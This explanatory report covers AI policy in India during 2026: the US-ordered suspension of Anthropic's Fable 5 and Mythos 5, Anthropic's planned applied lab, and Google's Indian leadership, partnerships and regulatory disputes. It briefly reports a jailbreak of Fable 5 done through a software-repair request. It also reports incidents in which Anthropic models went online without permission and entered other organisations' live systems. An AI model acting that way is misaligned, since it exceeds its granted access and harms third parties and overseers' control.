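On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

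The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in writing. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It obeyed the order but argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

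Indian developers and companies lost the two models overnight, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes. Tata Consultancy Services, also an OpenAI partner, had agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its staff. The timing was also awkward for the Indian government, because early in June India had joined the countries with access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model Anthropic offers to selected organisations for cybersecurity testing.

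Reactions in India split over what to build. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the AI investment platform Activate, told TechCrunch, "It completely changes things," according to The Crossbill. Pratyush Kumar, who runs the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned against confusing access with ownership, according to Business Today (2026). Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Sons chairman N. Chandrasekaran thought India should focus on applications, Outlook Business reported.

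All these people had commercial interests in the answer. Sarvam sells Indian models, while Infosys and Tata's IT business work with American labs. Kumar's distinction is still correct, because no customer could have prevented the shutdown. Nilekani and Chandrasekaran have a point about cost, but a company that builds applications on a foreign model needs a second model ready in case it loses access to the first.

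The Indian government responded by asking NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend how to become more self-reliant, according to Free Press Journal. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reported that the government also brought up the cutoff in Washington in late June.

The United States assured Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, that it would not cut off AI technology once it had provided it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* also reported his view that it was not yet time to regulate AI, a position he began to revise publicly the next month. The assurance would help companies that already depend on a model, but it does not oblige the United States to provide new models.

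Reports disagree on whether Mythos 5 returned to India along with Fable 5. The US government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, Anthropic said in a post quoted by DW, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) described both models as restored for users worldwide. But Lakshmi T reported in August that only selected American organisations had regained Mythos 5, and Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) attributed its continued absence from India to US restrictions. The last two accounts are more convincing, because Anthropic promised a global return only for Fable 5.

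Krishnan then said MeitY could fall back on testing critical software with other AI models that he considered 60–70% as capable as Mythos, Financial Express reported. He also encouraged government departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. Using other models reduces India's dependence on Anthropic, but the gap in capability could matter if attackers have stronger models than defenders.

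### The applied AI lab

Anthropic nevertheless continued to work with the Indian government. On 3 December 2026, during a three-day visit, Cuéllar announced an "applied frontier AI lab" that should start work in early 2027. It will have a small team of local engineers and begin with a few projects, according to IANS's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). Cuéllar said that Indian institutions would choose the problems and that Anthropic would help expand whatever worked.

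The lab will apply existing models to public services and will not do open-ended research, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India*, explains. Faisal places it in Bengaluru and Delhi, which other reports do not confirm. The plans include:

- Citizen services: the first projects could include government portals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026). Anthropic already works with the National e-Governance Division, which builds digital services for the government.
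- Cybersecurity: the lab could help to strengthen India's defences. Anthropic already supports the defensive work of CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team.
- Health, farming and teaching: the lab could build tools that help workers in their own languages. Anthropic's existing partners include Digital Green, which uses Claude to write advice for farmers, and Pratham, an education charity.

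Anthropic has not named the lab's head or announced its budget. Pandit's title suggests that he might oversee it, but that is unconfirmed.

Cuéllar also met Krishnan during the visit. Krishnan's ministry oversees the National e-Governance Division and CERT-In, and it is writing the overdue consultation paper on an AI law. Anthropic will therefore be helping parts of a ministry that may soon propose rules for the company. Officials could learn how the models behave by working with Anthropic, but they could also become reluctant to restrict a company whose engineers they rely on.

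The projects will need safeguards of their own. One national risk Mohanty described in March is that agents on public digital systems could send citizens' data to foreign companies for training. Work on government portals could create that risk unless the contracts and technical design prevent it. Officials also have reason to ask how much access the models will get. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gone online without permission and entered other organisations' live systems, as Lakshmi T reported. The company has not yet published the terms on which the lab will handle government data.

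## Google: the country head, the DeepMind lab and the policy post

Several executives share responsibility for Google's AI in India. Preeti Lobana runs the Indian business, Manish Gupta has led AI research in Bengaluru since 2019, and Amit Kumar is the interim head of Google Cloud India. The top government affairs post was empty in March 2026, and whether Google has filled it since is unconfirmed.

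| Person | Post | Latest evidence for the title | Before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preeti Lobana | Vice-president and country manager, Google India | 28 October 2026 | Google vice-president for customer solutions |
| Manish Gupta | Senior director, Google DeepMind, Bengaluru | 2025 | Head of IBM's and Xerox's research labs in India |
| Amit Kumar | Interim head, Google Cloud India | 7 October 2026 | Head of Google Cloud's business with Indian internet companies |
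| Kanishk | India legal head | July 2026, to start in September | Director of legal, Uber |
| Unconfirmed | Vice-president, government affairs and public policy, India | Vacant on 26 March 2026 | |

### Separate lines of management

Lobana took over as Google's country head for India in December 2024, when Sanjay Gupta left the job to run Google's Asia Pacific region. NDTV reported that Google put her in charge of sales and operations in India. She probably reports to Gupta, though Google has not published the reporting line.

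She still held the title in late October 2026, when she spoke to business owners at a Google Cloud event. She called AI "an economic equaliser" that gives a small team the same intelligence, speed and security as a global company, according to Rediff's *How Google Sees AI Driving India's Economic Growth* (2026). She also acknowledged that many growing businesses worry about the cost.

Google Cloud, which sells computing power and Gemini models to companies and public bodies, has its own managers. Its managing director for India, Sashikumar Sreedharan, resigned in October. Karan Bajwa, president of Google Cloud in Asia Pacific, announced that Amit Kumar would take over, according to Rediff's *Amit Kumar Takes Helm As Google Cloud India MD Steps Down* (2026).

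A month later, Sreedharan became president and chief business officer of the Indian AI company Sarvam. He will lead its sales to businesses and government, according to Rediff's *Sarvam Strengthens Leadership With Sashikumar Sreedharan As President And CBO* (2026). Sarvam has therefore hired someone who knows how Google sells to these customers, whom both companies want.

Manish Gupta works for Google DeepMind, and the policy staff report to a vice-president outside India. All these reporting lines probably meet only at Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. An Indian official with questions about Gemini's safety, a cloud contract and a YouTube video may need to ask three parts of the company.

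### The Bengaluru lab

Google announced the lab in September 2019 as Google Research India, its first AI lab in the country. The Week reported that Manish Gupta would lead it and work with universities and policymakers on health, education and farming. The lab has since become part of Google DeepMind. Gupta was a senior director there in 2025, but his title in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

Some of the lab's work provides data for Indian languages. In Project Vaani, which Google funds at the Indian Institute of Science, people across the country describe pictures in their own language. Because they speak without a script, the recordings capture dialects and everyday speech, which researchers can use to train and test speech recognition.

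Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's assistant, supported 25 Indian languages by July 2026, including Bhojpuri and Sanskrit, according to *Google Launches AI Tools, Partnerships for India* (2026). The number does not measure how well the assistant works in each language.

Indian fields are often tiny and irregular, and land records may be out of date, so the lab's farming project works from satellite images. One model traces the edges of each field. Another compares images taken through the season to estimate which crop is growing there and when the farmer sowed and harvested it. Developers can request these results for a particular area and use them in their own software.

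A bank could use the data to check a loan application without sending an inspector, and a state government could see where a crop is failing. The Indian company TerraStack combines Google's tools with weather data to give farmers local advice. A wrong guess about a crop could lead a bank to refuse a farmer a loan, so anyone who uses the data for such decisions needs a way to correct errors.

Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, said in March that the lab had also made fundamental contributions to Google's main models, according to Bizz Buzz's *India can democratise expertise with AI power* (2026). He did not say which. In health, he wants AI to give more Indians access to reliable expertise and to speed up drug discovery.

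On 5 August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

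There is no public sign that the change altered the Bengaluru lab's work or leadership, though it did change who is at the top of Manish Gupta's management chain. If DeepMind loses independence, the lab could face more pressure to work on products, but that is speculation.

### Four years of trouble with the policy post

In May 2022 Google made Archana Gulati its head of public policy in India. She had worked at the government think tank NITI Aayog and run the mergers division of the Competition Commission of India, according to Business Insider India's *Google India appoints former Modi think-tank official as policy head* (2022). She resigned after five months.

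Sreenivasa Reddy, who had worked for Microsoft and Apple, joined Google in September 2023. He quit in February 2025, according to Reuters' *Google loses second India policy head in as many years*. Inc42's *Google’s India Policy Head Sreenivasa Reddy Quits* reported that Google then asked Iarla Flynn, its policy head for northern Europe, to lead the Indian team temporarily.

On 25 February 2025 Wilson White, the vice-president who oversaw the Indian team, told staff about a reorganisation. A new vice-president would run all of Google's government affairs in India and report to him. Google would cut a few policy jobs and add others to support Cloud and YouTube. According to Storyboard18, White wrote that India needed "a distinct approach to government affairs" and that he did not plan to copy the structure elsewhere.

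The higher rank was meant to help the next policy head deal with other parts of Google as well as ministers. An unnamed senior executive told Storyboard18 that the job was a "gigantic task" because Google lacked people who understood Indian policy.

Thirteen months later, Google still had no permanent policy head in India. Kalra (2026), in *Google top India counsel quits in latest departure amid regulatory hurdles*, also reported that Bijoya Roy, Google's most senior lawyer in India, had resigned in February after 16 months. The vacancy and her resignation coincided with the India AI Impact Summit and the new three-hour takedown rule that month.

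Google filled the legal post first. It confirmed in July that Kanishk, Uber's director of legal, would join in September (Saluja, 2026, *Uber Director of Legal Kanishk leaves to join Google*). He specialises in mergers, defence procurement and general corporate advice.

Two trade notices seem to contradict the reports of a vacancy. Adgully's *Rajesh Rajan Appointed Head of Government Affairs and Public Policy* and a notice in Elets eGov, which spells his surname Ranjan, say he joined Google India from Microsoft as policy head. Neither notice is dated, but the one in Elets eGov links to news of a new cabinet secretary, India's top civil servant, who took office in August 2024, when Reddy was still in charge of policy.

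Google most likely gives the title "head" to several people who each run part of the policy team. Google's job advert *Head of Government Affairs and Public Policy*, which has the same title as Ranjan's job, describes responsibility for a "sub-function" and asks for experience with cloud, AI and data rules and with government procurement. Ranjan fits that description because he managed projects for MeitY and other ministries while at the consultancy KPMG. Salzburg Global's *Aditi Chaturvedi* lists another head of government affairs at Google India, for platforms and devices.

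Ranjan therefore probably ran cloud and AI policy, in a role below the vacant post. Google has not confirmed this, and his current title is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear whether Flynn is still the interim lead. White is the most senior person with a known link to the Indian team. Milken Institute's *Wilson L. White* describes him as responsible for government affairs across Asia Pacific. Karan Bhatia leads government affairs worldwide, according to Google's *Karan Bhatia*. *Meta reportedly seeks new India policy chief* (Popa, 19 November 2026) mentioned the reorganisation of Google's Indian policy team but named no new leader.

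If Google is still looking, it faces competition from Meta, which Popa reports also wants a vice-president to repair its relations with the Indian government. Aman Jain, who leads that work at Meta now, once held a similar job at Google, according to Meta (2025). Amlan Mohanty, Anthropic's policy head, also used to work on Google's policy staff.

### The DeepMind partnership with India

DeepMind announced a partnership with Indian public bodies on 18 February 2026, during the summit. It belongs to a programme called National Partnerships for AI, which builds on earlier work with the American and British governments. Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli (2026), in *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education*, describe several projects:

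- Science: the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government funding body, will help researchers use DeepMind's models. They include AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes in DNA affect genes, and AI Co-scientist, a group of AI agents that assists with research.
- Schools: DeepMind will build an assistant for the Atal Tinkering Labs, workshops that serve more than 10,000 schools. Teachers could point a camera at a student's broken circuit and get tips on how to mend it.
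- Textbooks: PM Publishers will print codes in two million books. Scanning one opens a version of Gemini set up to answer questions about that book.
- Electricity: the non-profit Open Climate Fix will use DeepMind's weather model to predict the output of wind and solar farms, so that grid operators can plan for sudden changes.

Some of this has moved quickly. In July Google launched ATL Saathi, an assistant for teachers in the Atal programme.

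The evidence of benefit is weaker. In an early analysis of a trial by Fab AI, students sought a deeper understanding in almost three-quarters of their conversations with Gemini, but this doesn't show whether they learned more. The electricity test improved wind forecasts by "up to 8%", which is the best result, and the average may be much lower.

Hassabis and colleagues give no budget or end date for the partnership. They mention a $30 million fund for AI in science, but applicants from any country can compete for it. Google's charity has also given $2 million to a language technology centre at IIT Bombay.

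The partnership is about using AI, and the announcement includes no plan for the government to test Google's models for dangerous capabilities. Researchers may still gain a lot from access to the models. About 180,000 people in India already use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

### The Visakhapatnam hub

Google's largest commitment in India is to infrastructure. In October 2025 it promised to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI data centre in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, Kalra reported. Pichai later described the site, in the port city of Visakhapatnam, as "part of" a $15 billion investment in India, so that sum may include other projects.

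The hub will have about a gigawatt of computing capacity, the level OpenAI's agreement with Tata could eventually reach. It will also have a landing point for undersea cables. On 18 February Google announced four new cable systems between India and the United States.

Lobana presents the investment as support for the IndiaAI Mission and as a source of computing power for Indian businesses of every size. Google has not said how much of the capacity Indian customers will get or what they will pay. Data centres of this size usually serve customers in many countries as well as the owner's products.

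Indian officials want the hub to succeed, so Google has reason to expect them to listen to it. But Google cannot easily move the hub once it is built, so it will also have more to lose from a bad relationship with the government. As with OpenAI's data centres, local servers would not protect Indian customers from an American order to cut off the models.

### What Google says about AI rules

Pichai told the summit on 19 February that governments have a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said they also have a role as users of AI in public services. All his examples were of this second role, including a Ugandan project to decide where to extend the electricity supply and buses in Memphis that scan roads for potholes.

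He did not name any rule that India should adopt or avoid. Google could accept either the voluntary approach India had at the time or the law its technology minister has since promised.

Pichai spent more time on access. He warned that the digital divide must not become an "AI divide" and said preventing this required investment in computing and cables, which Google sells. He also accepted that AI would automate some jobs, and pointed to training and new careers such as making YouTube videos.

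Google has been more specific about fraud. In June 2025, *Google's Safety Charter for India's AI-led Transformation* (Adkins and Lobana, 2025) argued that India's digital economy can grow only if people feel safe online. That November, Google described its work against voice cloning and "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police officers on a call and demand money. NDTV reported that Google said safety must be the foundation of AI. These are promises about Google's own products and do not amount to a position on what the law should require.

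Pichai promoted SynthID, Google's tool for marking AI-generated content with an invisible watermark that software can detect. He spoke the day before India's labelling rules took effect but did not mention them. SynthID could supply the traceable metadata or technical marking that the rules require, but it does not provide the visible label they also require. It also cannot identify deepfakes made with tools that don't add the watermark, so YouTube needs other methods for those videos.

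Google's view of India's proposed royalties for training data is unconfirmed. The company has a direct interest in the royalties because it trains Gemini and already faces legal challenges in India over AI training, according to Kalra. It is also unconfirmed whether Google has sent MeitY its own proposals for the new AI law.

### Takedowns, fraud and competition cases

Much of Google's contact with the Indian state concerns older products. Google has clashed with the government over IT rules and takedowns, Popa reported, citing Bloomberg. On 3 August 2026, representatives of Google, Meta, X and Snapchat appeared before parliament's IT committee at a hearing on social media. MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, also attended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google, Meta Representatives Appear Before Parliamentary IT Panel* (2026).

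Two days later the committee asked the government to act against Google India over fraudulent investment apps. Its letter cited a case in which Hyderabad police treated the "Google India Head" as a co-accused, after complainants said they lost more than 4.8 million rupees. Telangana Today's *PM’s speech removed from FB* (2026) quotes the letter, which refers to the executive by title. These are allegations, and the outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

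The case shows a practical problem with how Google divides responsibility. Police and politicians look for one person in India to hold to account, and the country head is the obvious choice. But Lobana's stated job is sales and operations, and teams elsewhere in Google decide how the company screens apps.

In August the home ministry's cybercrime centre also sent Google notices about fake banking pages on Firebase, its service for app developers. Criminals had used the pages to offer false card upgrades and reward points. Google replied that it had "strict policies" against phishing and fraud, worked closely with the authorities and assessed every government notice, according to Telangana Today. Google was describing its process, and critics would also want to know how long the pages stayed online.

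The competition cases have lasted longer. In October 2022 the Competition Commission fined Google about 13.4 billion rupees over its terms for phone makers that use Android, and about 9.4 billion over payments in its Play Store. An appeal tribunal upheld the first fine in 2023 but struck down some of the commission's orders. In 2025 the tribunal cut the second fine to about 2.2 billion. Both disputes went to the Supreme Court, and their current status is unconfirmed. The commission has also investigated Google's treatment of news publishers.

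Lobana has answered that competition makes the digital economy "richer" and that Google wants Android and the Play Store to thrive, according to Outlook Business' *India's Digital Eco a Powerhouse; Trust, Security Key to Sustain Momentum*. Google also cites the 5.3 trillion rupees it says Indian app publishers earned from Android and Google Play in 2025. The figure shows how much business passes through Google's systems, but it is not evidence against the complaint that Google uses its control of them to set unfair terms, and a large total could even support that complaint.

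These cases affect AI policy because most Indian smartphones run Android. Google can offer Gemini on those phones without requiring a download, and limits on pre-installed apps could weaken that advantage. Google's next policy head will therefore have to discuss AI with a government whose competition regulator has already penalised the company for how it distributes its software.
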